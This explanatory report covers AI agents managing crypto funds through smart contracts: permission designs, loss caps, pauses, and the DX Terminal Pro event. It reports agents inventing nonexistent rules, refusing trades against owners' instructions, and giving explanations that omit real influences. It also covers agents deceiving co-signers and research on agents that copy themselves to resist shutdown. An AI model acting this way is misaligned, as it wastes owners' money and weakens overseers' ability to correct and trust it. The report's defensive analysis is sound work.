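# Risks of autonomous AI agents controlling funds through smart contracts

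## How does an AI agent come to control money held in a smart contract?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that reads information, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each step. Since late 2024, developers have been giving such agents authority to trade cryptocurrency, lend it or move it between investments on behalf of whoever deposited it. Some agents manage a fund, which pools money from several people, while others run many separate accounts. The money usually sits in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that holds assets and moves them only according to its coded rules. Those rules limit what the agent can do with the money.

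Software has traded on people's behalf for decades, but no broker or exchange can cancel a blockchain transaction after it settles, so an agent's mistake or a theft usually can't be undone.

### Keys, tokens and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. According to *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), the computers group transactions into blocks, link each block cryptographically to the one before it, and follow a shared protocol to agree on the ledger's current state. Each computer keeps a copy of the ledger. A transaction is a signed instruction to change the ledger, such as "send 1 ETH to this address" or "run this function of that program". ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain and of Base, a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum.

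The signature comes from a private key, a long secret number. The network checks the signature mathematically and needs no name, password or phone call. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, calls signing authority a "bearer asset", meaning that whoever has the key controls the money, much as whoever has a banknote can spend it. A program can hold a key as easily as a person can, so an AI agent can control money without a bank account or a legal identity.

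A token is an entry in a contract's table of balances. It can represent a currency, a fraction of a vault, or very little, as with a memecoin, which people trade around a joke or a theme. The contract that keeps the table runs on every computer in the network, which is why *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes blockchains as "trusted computers". The computers must agree on the result, so no single operator can quietly run a different program from the published one. A liquidity pool is a common kind of contract that holds reserves of two or more tokens and lets anyone trade against them at a price set by a formula.

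Nobody can undo a settled transaction, because altering it would mean altering its block. That would break the link to every later block, and the rest of the network would have to replace its own copies with the altered ones. A contract's developers can build in a delay or a recovery route beforehand, and a recipient can choose to send money back, but the ledger itself has no way to reverse a transaction. Algithami contrasts this with an ordinary web request, where a mistaken call to a weather service produces a wrong forecast and no lasting harm.

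### One trade from start to finish

The best-documented example is DX Terminal Pro, an event in February and March 2026 in which agents traded real ETH for 12 memecoins on Base over 21 days. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the event's builders, describes the whole path from a user's wishes to a settled trade. The following example uses invented amounts to show how the real system works, starting with 1 ETH in a vault (a smart contract that holds the money an agent may manage).

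Every four or five minutes, the system reads the current prices, the vault's balances, the agent's recent actions and the owner's instructions, which consist of five sliders and some written strategy. The owner's settings are stored on the blockchain, so there is an authoritative record of what the owner asked for. Software combines these inputs into a single prompt and passes it to the language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

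The model must output exactly one structured command: buy, sell or observe. If it outputs a command to spend 20% of the vault's ETH on a certain token, no money moves yet, because the output is only text.

Conventional software with no language model in it now checks the proposal. It confirms that the token is on the permitted list, that the vault has 0.2 ETH to spend, that the trade is no larger than the owner's maximum, and that the slippage tolerance (the largest shortfall from the expected result that the trade allows) is within bounds. If any check fails, the system discards the proposal and the vault waits for the next cycle.

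If the proposal passes, the software builds a blockchain transaction that calls the vault's swap function. The key that signs it has an operator role, which permits trading but not withdrawals. When the network executes the call, the vault pays 0.2 ETH into a liquidity pool on the exchange Uniswap and receives tokens in return, less a 2.3% charge (0.0046 ETH). If the price has moved so far that the vault would receive fewer tokens than the accepted minimum, the transaction fails and the vault keeps its ETH. Otherwise the trade is final, and the new balances appear in the next prompt.

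The system ran about 7.5 million of these cycles and produced roughly 300,000 on-chain actions, or one for every 25 cycles. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled. That figure excludes proposals the checks had already rejected, and a transaction can settle even if the trade is bad, so it measures how reliably the system executes submitted transactions, not how reliable the model is.

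Other systems follow much the same sequence. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes it in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. Components called Providers put wallet balances and price data into the prompt, the model selects an Action such as a token swap, and Evaluators then update the agent's memory. Trading is an optional plugin, so not every ElizaOS agent can handle money.

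Who signs the transaction varies more. Algithami's classification starts with agents that only read the chain and agents that draft transactions for somebody else to authorise. It then covers delegated execution, in which the agent acts within permissions the owner has granted, autonomous signing, in which the agent's own software can produce a valid signature, and finally several agents working together. The meaning of "the agent controls the money" therefore depends on which key signs and what the contract lets that key do.

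### How a vault keeps track of its owners

When many people deposit into one vault, the contract has to record who owns how much while the agent's trading changes the total. It does this with vault shares, tokens that entitle their holder to a fraction of the vault's assets. A new depositor receives

*new shares = deposit × existing shares ÷ existing assets*

Suppose Ana opens a vault with 100 ETH and receives 100 shares. (The first deposit needs a starting rate, since there are no existing shares to divide by. One share per unit is a natural choice.) The agent then makes a profit, Ben joins with 12 ETH, and the agent makes a loss:

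| Event | Assets (ETH) | Shares | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana deposits 100 ETH | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| The agent gains 20 ETH | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Ben deposits 12 ETH and receives 10 shares | 132 | 110 | 1.20 |
| The agent loses 10% | 118.8 | 110 | 1.08 |

Ben receives 10 shares for his 12 ETH (12 × 100 ÷ 120). The formula is designed to keep the value per share unchanged when he joins, so he gets none of the profit that the agent made before then. Both members bear the later loss in proportion to their shares. Ben's holding drops from 12 ETH to 10.8 ETH, and Ana's falls to 108 ETH. A member who withdraws receives shares × assets ÷ total shares, which is the same calculation in reverse.

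"Existing assets" has to mean net asset value, which is the assets at current market prices minus any debts. If the contract had still valued the vault at 100 ETH when Ben arrived, he would have received 12 shares for his 12 ETH. Those shares would have been worth about 14.1 ETH, and the extra 2.1 ETH would have come from Ana.

Much of this is now standard. The lending protocol Morpho builds its vaults to a common specification, ERC-4626, which lets other programs handle vault shares in a uniform way. In *Decentralised Multi-Manager Fund Framework*, Abgaryan, Sharma and Tobkin (2025) propose a more elaborate version, in which people and AI agents submit competing strategies and a vault issues tokens for fractional ownership of the resulting portfolio.

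### Shared vaults, separate vaults and token treasuries

AlphaVault, from the company Theoriq, is a vault that pools money from many depositors. In its launch announcement of 5 December, Theoriq (2025) said that specialised AI agents would manage risk and rebalance users' capital on their own. According to DefiLlama, a site that tallies the money inside smart contracts, AlphaVault takes deposits of ETH and spreads them over several strategies. Some earn a fixed yield, while others borrow against a deposit on the lending protocol Aave and reinvest the loan, which magnifies both the yield and the risk. Because the money is pooled, a poor decision costs each depositor in proportion to their shares.

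DX Terminal Pro instead kept each owner's money in a separate vault, so one owner's losing trade did not reduce another's balance. It had 3,505 funded vaults, at most one per wallet. Because the money was not pooled, there were no vault shares. A follow-up study, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that 4,984 ETH was deposited and 4,589 withdrawn. All the vaults used the same model, prompt template and checking software, so a flaw in the template could affect all 3,505 at once.

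The agent project ai16z, later renamed Eliza, has a treasury and an agent token, which is a tradable token issued around an agent project. The token may carry no claim on the assets the agent manages. Someone who buys it on the open market pays the previous holder, and the treasury may receive none of that money. No share formula ties the token's price to the treasury's contents. Yu and colleagues found that the ai16z token's total market value peaked at about $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, while the treasury never held more than about $23 million. The token's peak value was roughly 118 times the treasury's.

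### How autonomous are the agents in use?

As far as anyone can check, AI agents have less control over funds than their marketing suggests. Yu and colleagues began with 1,900 crypto projects that carried an AI label, narrowed them to 1,035 investment agents, and picked ten for close study. They chose the ten for size and variety, so the sample is not representative. Only three, Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, actively traded with what they call pooled funds. That count may be too high, because the survey's table lists Alpha Arena's capital as proprietary. Alpha Arena is a live contest between language models and did not trade the public's savings. Of the other seven, two placed money in passive strategies and five gave advice or ran simulated trades. One of the advisers, TrueNorth, could carry out a trade through the user's wallet, but only after the user approved it.

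Even for projects that published their wallet addresses, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether a model or a person had started any given trade, because a valid signature proves only that the key was used. An employee clicking a button with that key leaves the same record as a model acting alone. The developers they interviewed made only modest claims. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents, said that most agents there were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level".

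The survey's list of projects dates from November 2025. Since then, money has flowed into such products and mostly out again. On 19 November 2026, the 39 protocols in DefiLlama's "AI Agents" category held $16.23 million. About half of it was in ZyFAI, which moves users' deposits between lending and yield protocols from individual smart wallets. Giza, which also gives each user a separate account, had been far larger at the start of the year, according to DefiLlama's *Giza (GIZA)*.

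| Product | Arrangement | Peak | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giza | Separate accounts | $45.61 million (20 January 2026) | $12,700 (19 November) |
| ZyFAI | Separate accounts | $11.57 million (31 January 2026) | $8.04 million (19 November) |
| Theoriq, all vaults | Shared vaults | $5.1 million (12 March 2026) | $165,791 (25 November) |

AlphaVault alone accounted for $64,517 in late November. Withdrawals and a lower ETH price also shrink the total, so a fall does not mean that depositors lost that much. Totals also vary widely by source. DefiLlama's figure for Giza, which covers two of its products, Arma and Pulse, was $24.71 million on 30 November 2025, while Yu and colleagues give $6.9 million for the same day. DefiLlama lists Theoriq's vaults under a different heading, "Onchain Capital Allocator", so the $16.23 million does not include them.

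Counting vaults by whether they appear automated, rather than by how they are labelled, gives a much larger total. ASPERN's *Agents in vaults*, a live tally on a lesser-known data site, showed $4.68 billion in late November 2026 in 356 vaults that appeared to trade automatically but whose operators had declared nothing. The 2,392 vaults that were openly run by software, or that sat on a venue built for it, held only $669,400 in total. The larger figure is weak evidence about AI because, as ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital* warns, an automated manager need not be an AI system. A fixed script that trades on a timer would look much the same from outside. ASPERN's *Agent-managed vaults*, apparently an earlier edition of the site, reported that no model was named for any of the 632 vaults it tracked, and the blockchain does not record which model a vault uses.

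Software called an "agent" may not use AI to decide where money goes. The asset manager kpk advertises vaults in which a "Rebalancing Agent" moves depositors' money between Morpho's lending markets. The announcement of those vaults, reposted by the exchange MEXC, describes the agents as "not AI systems but logic-based programmes". Rule-based software seems to be the usual choice where larger sums are involved. Cambrian's *Agentic Finance Landscape Q1 2026* (2026), an industry report, found that the products with the most money still relied on it to allocate capital and used language models for the interface, finding information and analysis.

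DX Terminal Pro is the clearest exception. Owners could set a strategy, pause the agent or close the vault, but in normal operation they could not pick a trade. Its builders also kept a log linking each prompt and model response to the transaction that followed, a link that a blockchain does not record. Outsiders can check the trades on the blockchain, but they must trust the company's log for the link between model and trade. Its successor, which ran from June 2026, let users create their own agents to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price without an expiry date. By mid-August, between 500 and 599 agents had used it, most of them trading simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. Six of the 19 users in the real-money part had trades on record, ranging from $14 to $2,000.

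## What limits can be placed on the agent, and who can stop it?

An agent that controls money will eventually sign a transaction its owner regrets, because it made a mistake or an outsider misled it. How much the owner can lose depends on decisions made beforehand about which key the agent holds, what the contract lets that key do, and who can revoke it.

### Four ways to grant authority

The simplest way to give an agent money is to hand it the private key of an ordinary account. The network then accepts whatever the agent signs, and the owner cannot cancel the key. If something goes wrong, the owner can only use a copy of the key to move the remaining money elsewhere before more is lost. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payment systems for AI agents, calls this a poor fit for autonomous software, which needs delegated authority rather than absolute control.

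The alternatives keep the money in a smart contract, which can accept different instructions from different keys. An operator role lets the agent's key call only certain functions of a vault. The TON blockchain has a wallet with separate keys, which is in developer preview and has not yet been audited. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent generates its own pair of keys and the contract stores the public key next to the owner's address, so the agent and the owner never need to share a key. The limit on the agent comes from the list of functions that the contract accepts from its key, not from the separate key itself.

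A temporary key, often called a session key, has an expiry date and a spending allowance. ZeroQuant's *PermissionManagerV2 Contract*, the documentation of one such system, lists the limits an owner can attach to a key: daily and per-transaction limits in dollars, a maximum position size, maximum slippage and leverage (trading with borrowed money), and lists of permitted operations and protocols. The vault checks each operation against the PermissionManagerV2 contract, which also records the spending.

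Under joint approval, the contract releases money only when a set number of keyholders sign, for example two out of three. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) suggest that the co-signers could be people or more trusted agents.

| Arrangement | What a compromised agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Full private key | Send the whole balance anywhere in one transaction |
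| Operator role for trading | Trade until little is left, or buy at terrible prices from an accomplice |
| Temporary key with an allowance | The same, but only up to the allowance and until the key expires |
| Joint approval | Nothing alone, but the other signers may approve a harmful proposal by mistake |

An agent that can trade but cannot withdraw funds can still pass money to a thief. If it pays the thief 10 ETH for tokens worth 1 ETH, the thief gains 9 ETH, and the blockchain records an ordinary trade.

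Joint approval closes that route as long as the other signers pay attention, but it is slow. The agents in DX Terminal Pro together carried out about ten on-chain actions a minute, too many for a central team to examine. That is only about four a day per vault owner, which a person could manage, but the agents traded around the clock, and some proposals would have gone stale while the owner slept. Marino and Juels also warn that agents might deceive people into approving transactions without real scrutiny. Replacing the human signers with more agents removes the delay, but agents that run the same model on the same data may well make the same mistake.

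### What DX Terminal Pro allowed

DX Terminal Pro used an operator role with real money. Barton and colleagues, the event's builders, gave the agent's key access to a single trading function. The agent could swap tokens on Uniswap, but it could not withdraw money, change settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call other contracts.

Owners set the maximum share of the vault's ETH that an agent could spend on each trade, from 5% to 100%, and the slippage tolerance, from 0.1% to 50%. At the loosest settings, an agent could spend all the vault's ETH in one swap and receive as few as half the tokens it expected.

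When the event launched, its operator DXRG (2026) told participants they could withdraw their capital at any time. Barton and colleagues describe a narrower right to withdraw only ETH that the agent had not invested. If the vault held memecoins, somebody had to sell them first.

All these restrictions applied only to the operator's key, not the owner's. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro* is a set of instructions for connecting an outside AI assistant to a vault, and the instructions call for the owner's private key. An assistant with that key can raise the trade cap from 5% to 100%, rewrite the strategy and withdraw the ETH. An owner who followed the instructions therefore gave a second agent nearly full control of the vault, including power over the restricted agent. The page recorded only three installs a week, so the practice was probably rare.

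### Contract, software or prompt

The ban on withdrawals in DX Terminal Pro was part of the vault contract, so no output from the model could get around it. The contract also stored the values of the trade and slippage caps, but Barton and colleagues describe these caps as backend constraints, which the company's software checked before it submitted a trade. They do not say whether the contract checked them too. If it did not, someone who stole the operator's key could exceed the caps by sending transactions straight to the contract.

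The owner's five sliders were even weaker, since they only changed the text that the model read. Agents still responded to them, spending about 2% of their available ETH at a time at the lowest Trade Size setting and about 95% at the highest. A high-priority written strategy could override some of the sliders' guidance, but neither the strategy nor the sliders could lift the hard caps.

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the computing resources that agents consume, makes the same distinction. Soft limits appear in the prompt and rely on the agent's cooperation, while hard limits halt the agent whatever it does. But because the framework's monitor counts usage after each action, even a hard limit cannot prevent the action that exceeds it. A smart contract, by contrast, can cancel a transaction that breaks a rule and restore every balance to what it was before.

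Checks by outside software have another weakness. The software examines a transaction before the network executes it, and the state of the blockchain can change in between. The creator of a token might raise its transfer fee in those few seconds, for instance. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes a way to join the software check to the contract:

1. Software simulates the transaction and records how each of the wallet's balances would change.
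2. It tests those changes against the owner's rules, at every price within 0.5% of the current one.
3. It sets a minimum for each balance, based on the simulated result but allowing the wallet to receive up to 1% less. It proves that any result meeting these minimums satisfies the rules, and attaches them to the transaction.
4. The wallet contract executes the transaction, compares the real balances with the minimums, and cancels everything if any of them falls short.

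Ghosh tried this on 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. The full system prevented 93.6% of the harmful scenarios and let through 97.5% of the harmless ones. A fixed allowlist of approved contracts, functions and recipients prevented 71.4% of the harm, and simulation without the final check on the blockchain prevented 57.9%. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the blockchain changed after the software's check. Simulation alone missed all 50, but the attacker gained nothing in any of them with the full system. Since Ghosh designed the scenarios, the percentages are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often each would work in practice. The protection also depends on keeping the signing key away from the agent, which could otherwise call a wallet function that skips the checks.

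*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends placing simple limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved counterparties, as close to the wallet as possible. Questions of judgement, such as whether an approved counterparty is suitable, don't fit in a contract and have to stay with outside software or people. Rules on the blockchain are easier to enforce, but they are rigid, they cost money to run, and competitors can read them.

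### Why a cap on each trade does not cap the total

A limit on the size of each trade slows an agent's losses without stopping them. If every trade loses a share *c* of the current balance, then after *n* trades

*remaining balance = starting balance × (1 − c)ⁿ*

Take the tightest trade cap in DX Terminal Pro, 5%, and suppose that everything the agent buys becomes worthless. After 20 trades the vault has 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its money left. It has lost 64%, and at 12 trades an hour this takes 100 minutes. Even a 1% cap, which the event did not offer, would only have postponed the outcome:

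| Share of the balance lost per trade | Lost after 20 trades (100 minutes) | Lost after 288 trades (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 94% |
| 5% | 64% | more than 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

The agents in the event normally traded far less often. The system ran each one 12 to 15 times an hour, and even at the highest activity setting they traded in only 16.8% of those runs. At that pace, 20 trades take eight to ten hours. But the prompt set that pace, so it doesn't show how fast a compromised agent would trade.

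Fees alone can also cause large losses. If the agent swaps the entire balance twenty times, in ten purchases and ten sales, and pays the event's 2.3% fee each time, the vault keeps 0.977²⁰ of its money, a loss of 37%. This happens even if no price moves and every swap delivers exactly what the exchange quoted.

### Limits on the total, and what they cost

A daily cap limits how much an agent may trade in a day. If the cap is 10% of the morning's balance, a compromised agent can lose at most 10% through that day's trades, but up to 52% over a week if nobody notices. The cap also slows legitimate trading. Moving the whole balance into a new investment takes about ten days, nearly half the length of DX Terminal Pro. If sales count towards the cap, the agent may be unable to get out of a collapsing token.

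If a daily cap resets at a fixed hour, an agent can use up its allowance just before the reset and again just after, trading twice the intended amount within minutes. A cap in dollars also needs a price feed, a service that supplies the contract with each token's price. ZeroQuant uses Chainlink. If the feed reports too low a price for the token the agent is spending, the agent can spend more than the owner intended.

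A loss limit counts only the money that trading destroys, so an agent can trade large amounts as long as it gets fair prices. Ghosh's wallet applies two such limits at once, with these values in the tests:

*loss on this transaction ≤ 3% of the value sent out + $25*

*losses so far in this session + loss on this transaction ≤ $5,000*

If the agent sends $10,000 and receives tokens worth $9,800, it loses $200. The first rule allows a loss of up to $325, so the trade goes through, but 25 such trades use up the session's budget. Ghosh tested this with an attacker whose liquidity pool paid 98.5% of a fair price. The agent traded there 20 to 30 times in a row, and each trade satisfied the first rule. All nine harmful scenarios that the system failed to prevent were slow drains of this kind. The session budget kept the largest loss to $4,760, from a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The budget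 covers only one session, so it would not limit the total losses of an agent that could open new sessions at will.

Loss limits of this kind compare prices at the moment of the trade, so buying a memecoin at its market price does not count as a loss, even if the coin is worthless the next day. The limits also require a reliable price for every asset the agent handles. Ghosh's system blocks transfers of tokens that have no price, which would rule out many new memecoins.

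Another design tracks the value of the whole fund. The trading software described in *agentic operator*, which manages vaults on the platform RigoBlock, simulates each trade and blocks it if the vault's net asset value would fall more than 10% below a baseline. The baseline is the higher of the value just before the trade and the value over the past 24 hours. Suppose the 24-hour figure is 100 ETH and the vault is already down to 95. The software would block a trade that took it to 89, even though that trade loses only 6% of what is left. This stops the repeated small losses that a cap on each trade lets through. But the software can't stop the vault's tokens from losing value, and the rule can backfire when they do. If the market falls overnight and takes the vault to 85 ETH, any trade leaves the value below 90, so the rule, read literally, blocks even a sensible sale into a safer asset.

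A tight loss limit soon blocks ordinary trading in high-fee markets. With a fee of 2.3% per swap and a daily loss limit of 5%, an agent could swap its whole balance only twice a day, since a third swap would bring its loss from fees to 6.7%.

A delay makes the agent announce a transaction and wait before executing it, so that someone can object. It only helps if someone is watching during the wait. Barton and colleagues mention daily moves of 10–50% as typical for the event's tokens, and in such a market an hour's wait can ruin a good trade. Announcing a trade also gives other traders time to act on it. Delays are better suited to rare and consequential actions, such as changing the agent's limits or replacing its key. An owner can allow limits to be tightened instantly but require a delay before they are loosened.

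Allowlists restrict the agent to named tokens, contracts or recipients, such as DX Terminal Pro's 12 memecoins. They are easy to check and stop the simplest thefts, such as a payment to an unknown address. They don't prevent a bad trade in an approved token, and in Ghosh's tests the allowlist missed 40 of the 50 attacks in which the blockchain's state changed after the check. The agent also can't use a better market until somebody adds it to the list, and depositors have to trust whoever maintains that list.

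### Pausing and selling

Limiting the total amount that can leave a vault in a given period gives people time to step in. If a vault can lose at most 1% of its balance an hour and the owner takes six hours to notice and pause it, the loss is at most about 6%. Without the limit, the vault may lose everything in that time. The owner still needs to be able to pause the vault, because the limit only slows the losses.

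*Lessons Not Learned* (2026) used a computer model to replay 65 hacks of bridges, which are systems that move tokens from one blockchain to another. The hacks had caused total losses of $3.52 billion. Combining a rate limit with an emergency stop reduced the modeled losses to $120 million, although neither control keeps an attacker out. Bridges aren't agent-run funds, and real staff may react more slowly than the model assumes, but the two controls would limit losses from an agent-run fund in the same way.

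A pause can stop some or all of a vault's functions. Divigent's *Security*, the documentation of a small project, describes one that stops new deposits but leaves withdrawals open, so nobody can use it to trap money. This protects people who have not yet deposited, but it does not stop an agent from trading away existing depositors' money. DX Terminal Pro's owners could pause the agent itself, which stops new trades but leaves the vault holding its existing tokens. A pause that blocks every function is safest against theft, but it can do harm if the vault has borrowed money, because nobody can repay the loan or add collateral while prices fall.

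An emergency sale goes further than a pause by converting the holdings back into a safer asset. Owners in DX Terminal Pro also had this option. A sale turns an uncertain loss into a definite one, often at a poor price, because a large sale in a small market pushes the price down. It can also fail in more ways than a pause. On the vault platform Superform, an emergency exit from an investment works only if the investment is on an approved list and has an active withdrawal function, the necessary cryptographic proofs are available, and a working key is ready to sign. If the operator cancels the exit, transactions already in progress still settle. Superform therefore tells operators to pause when the whole vault is unsafe and to use the exit when only one investment is unsafe.

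Choosing who holds these controls means trading speed against trust. One person with a key can act within minutes, but can also pause the vault by mistake or for personal gain. A vote of all token holders is harder to abuse but may finish after the money has gone. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 705 exploits and found that the time needed to contain them varied with who had the authority to act. They also found that narrow measures, such as freezing one account or disabling one feature, contained attacks about as successfully as halting a whole protocol, and slightly faster in the typical case. For a fund, this suggests that suspending the agent's permission is a better first response than freezing everyone's money.

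Some projects separate the power to stop from the power to restart. Lido's *DeFi Wrapper roles and permissions* says an emergency committee can pause deposits, but resuming them requires a governance decision with a built-in delay. A false alarm then causes some delay, while an attacker who takes over the committee gains little. *Staking manager may become locked*, by the security auditor Zellic, describes a risk of this separation. One company could pause a client's vaults, but only the client's administrator could reopen them. If the administrator lost the key, the money inside might stay locked. Zellic rated this as unlikely but of medium severity.

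If no one can pause the contract, the agent continues for as long as its key works and the money lasts. Depositors in a shared vault can then protect themselves only by withdrawing, if the contract allows it and the vault still has enough to pay them. Some developers let a contract's pause expire to show that they have given up control. This removes the risk that an insider abuses the pause, but also makes it unavailable in an emergency. When an attacker struck the exchange Balancer in November 2025, Elem and Talmon report that the attack was contained in pools whose pause window was still open. Pools past their window could no longer be protected this way.

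### Agents that no one can switch off

So far, a person has always been behind the agent, but some researchers worry about agents that own their money outright. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes harm by an AI agent unusually hard to stop. A bank can freeze an account, but in general no one can freeze a balance on a public blockchain or remove a contract from it. Addresses carry no names, so investigators may not learn which agent is responsible or who runs it. A contract the agent has deployed, such as a pyramid scheme, can keep taking people's money after the agent has stopped.

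*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels by which an agent might get to that point. A level 1 agent uses tools but depends on a human sponsor for money and computers, so stopping it is trivial. At level 2, its expected revenue at least covers its costs for computing, tools and transaction fees, but shutting down the machine it runs on still stops it, however much money it has. At level 3, it rents new machines and copies itself onto them, and it survives if new copies appear faster than people can take them down. At level 4, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.

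Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet alone does not put an agent on this path. They distinguish "autonomous" in the sense of making its own decisions from "autonomous" in the sense of resisting shutdown, and argue that the first does not bring about the second. Today's agents run on servers, and whoever operates the servers can shut the agents down. A wallet only lets an agent pay for things without asking each time. Ari Juels is an author of both the warning and the reply, and the disagreement is mostly about how long the reply will stay true.

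That depends on how close agents are to level 3. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues cited experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. On outside infrastructure, models completed many of the separate steps but not the whole sequence, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Making a profit is another obstacle, because an agent can complete a job and still spend more on computing than it is paid. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive test measures both revenue and costs, but they expect more kinds of work to become profitable for agents as running costs fall.

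Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer, but argue that they cannot prevent them entirely, because an agent could spread over several providers and countries. Marino and Juels, however, acknowledge that blockchains are easier to control than their basic design suggests. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify their customers, the issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze those tokens, and some networks can also freeze funds. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had active functions for freezing money and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

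The server's operator can stop an agent that manages other people's deposits by turning off its software, and the vault's owner can stop it by revoking its key's permission. Revoking the key works even if copies of the agent are running elsewhere, because the vault no longer accepts their instructions. Turning off the server is less reliable, since anyone else who has the key can still use it. It also leaves the fund's investments and debts in place with no one managing them. If the agent held the only key and that key is lost with the server, the depositors' money is locked up.

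## How does an agent lose or misuse money when nobody attacks it?

Even without an attacker, an agent can lose or misuse money through transactions that the limits on its key allow. It can sell for a reason it made up, or give away a thousand times what it meant to. Some agents have also knowingly broken a rule to finish a task.

### Rehearsals for DX Terminal Pro

The most detailed record of such errors comes from the weeks before DX Terminal Pro opened. Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. A typical test ran about 2,000 agents for many cycles, because some errors appear only once an agent has a history to react to.

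Between these runs, the team replayed 3,000 saved scenarios. Each one held the market data, the vault's holdings, the owner's strategy and the slider settings constant, so they could trace a change in behaviour to a change in the prompt. They took 60 samples at each slider level because the model's output varies even on identical input.

To learn why the agents acted, the team had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 4,900 samples of their written reasoning and label what had led each agent to trade, hold off or pick a particular amount. The team checked these labels against behaviour they could count, such as the number of trades. Then they made a small change to the prompt, often to a single sentence, and measured the behaviour again.

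### Rules that nobody wrote

In the early tests, agents cited a nonexistent rule, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The agents' memory made this worse because each prompt listed the agent's recent decisions, so an agent that had once sold for an invented reason could treat that sale as a precedent. At a fee of 2.3% per swap, selling a token and buying it back costs about 4.5% of the money involved, and an agent that keeps following a false rule pays this repeatedly.

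The team removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt, stated that past decisions were context, not precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The final prompt also listed specific motives to avoid, including a "zero-balance requirement" and "mandatory redeployment". After these changes, invented rules appeared in 3% of sell decisions.

That figure is based on what the agents wrote. A prompt that forbids named rules might stop the model from naming them without changing how it sells. The team's checks on actual trading reduce this worry, but one of their experiments shows that agents' explanations can omit what influenced their choices. In a benchmark called MEMEbench, the team rebuilt live trading scenarios and rotated the tokens' names, using 383 names over 18,560 model calls. Agents picked tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited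 only market data.

Some agents also began to justify their decisions by the system's own timing, with reasons such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago". A tick was the builders' word for one five-minute cycle, an interval chosen for engineering reasons that carried no information about prices. The team banned fixed rhythms and filtered the agents' memory so that a string of identical entries would not turn into a habit. They report fewer cases afterwards but give no percentage. The final prompt still required agents to wait eight ticks before buying back a token they had just sold, so they had to count ticks for this rule while ignoring them in other decisions.

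### One sentence about fees

Between versions 2.8 and 2.9 of the prompt, the team moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph to the first, without changing the wording, the model or the market. The share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned the fees rose from 3% to 74%.

Agents that read about the fee first often refused to trade because of it. At the worst point, fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of decisions to hold off. The fee does matter, since a token has to rise by 4.8% before an agent that buys and later sells it breaks even:

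*(1 − 0.023)² × (1 + required rise) = 1*

But the event's tokens typically moved by 10–50% a day, so the fee alone was not a good reason to stay out of every trade. After the team presented the fee alongside these price moves, the share of decisions to stay out for that reason fell below 10%.

Whether this helped the owners is less clear. A 10–50% move can go either way, and an agent that never bought a memecoin would have kept all its ETH. The team counted inaction as a failure because agents were ignoring owners who had asked for active trading, so the improvement is in following instructions and says little about profit. (The protocol also took 2.0 points of the 2.3% fee on each swap, so idle agents brought it less.)

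The order of the instructions in the prompt caused a second problem. A high-priority strategy should have overridden the general guidance on how often to trade, but that guidance came first and still accounted for 68.6% of decisions to hold off. The team fixed this by moving the exception for high-priority strategies ahead of the general guidance, so that the model checked for such a strategy before reading anything that might block it.

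### Soft numbers and a misunderstood payout

Version 2.9 also introduced percentages for how often an agent at each Trading Activity level should observe rather than trade. The team meant them as a loose guide to pace, but the model treated them as targets. By version 2.12, agents whose owners chose the highest setting traded in only 8.3% of cycles, compared with 12.9% on the setting below and 10.7% on the middle one. The team replaced the percentages with comparative wording, which restored the intended order. In the live event, agents on the highest setting traded six times as often as those on the lowest.

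Some agents similarly misread "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and rebalanced towards them every tick. If a holding grows to 36% of the vault and the agent sells the extra 3%, the fee is only 0.07% of the vault, but an agent that did this every tick would lose about 18% of its money in a day. Conventional software doesn't make this mistake because a ceiling in code only blocks amounts above it, which is another reason to put numerical limits in the checks instead of the prompt.

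The error that looked most expensive came from an unusual rule of the game. From time to time, the event eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the ETH in its liquidity pool to buy the leading token, and compensated holders of the eliminated token from a reserve. In a pre-launch test, the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed as it approached elimination. The prompt presented the crash first, and the agents concluded that their investment had failed. They placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have been worth more because of the compensation.

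The team rewrote the passage to begin with the payout and otherwise stayed close to the event's own description of its rules, without telling the agents to hold. In the affected test group, the share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, the largest change in the series of tests. Anyone can issue a token with its own payout rules, so agents elsewhere will encounter many contracts like this one, and a model's general knowledge of markets can lead it to the wrong decision.

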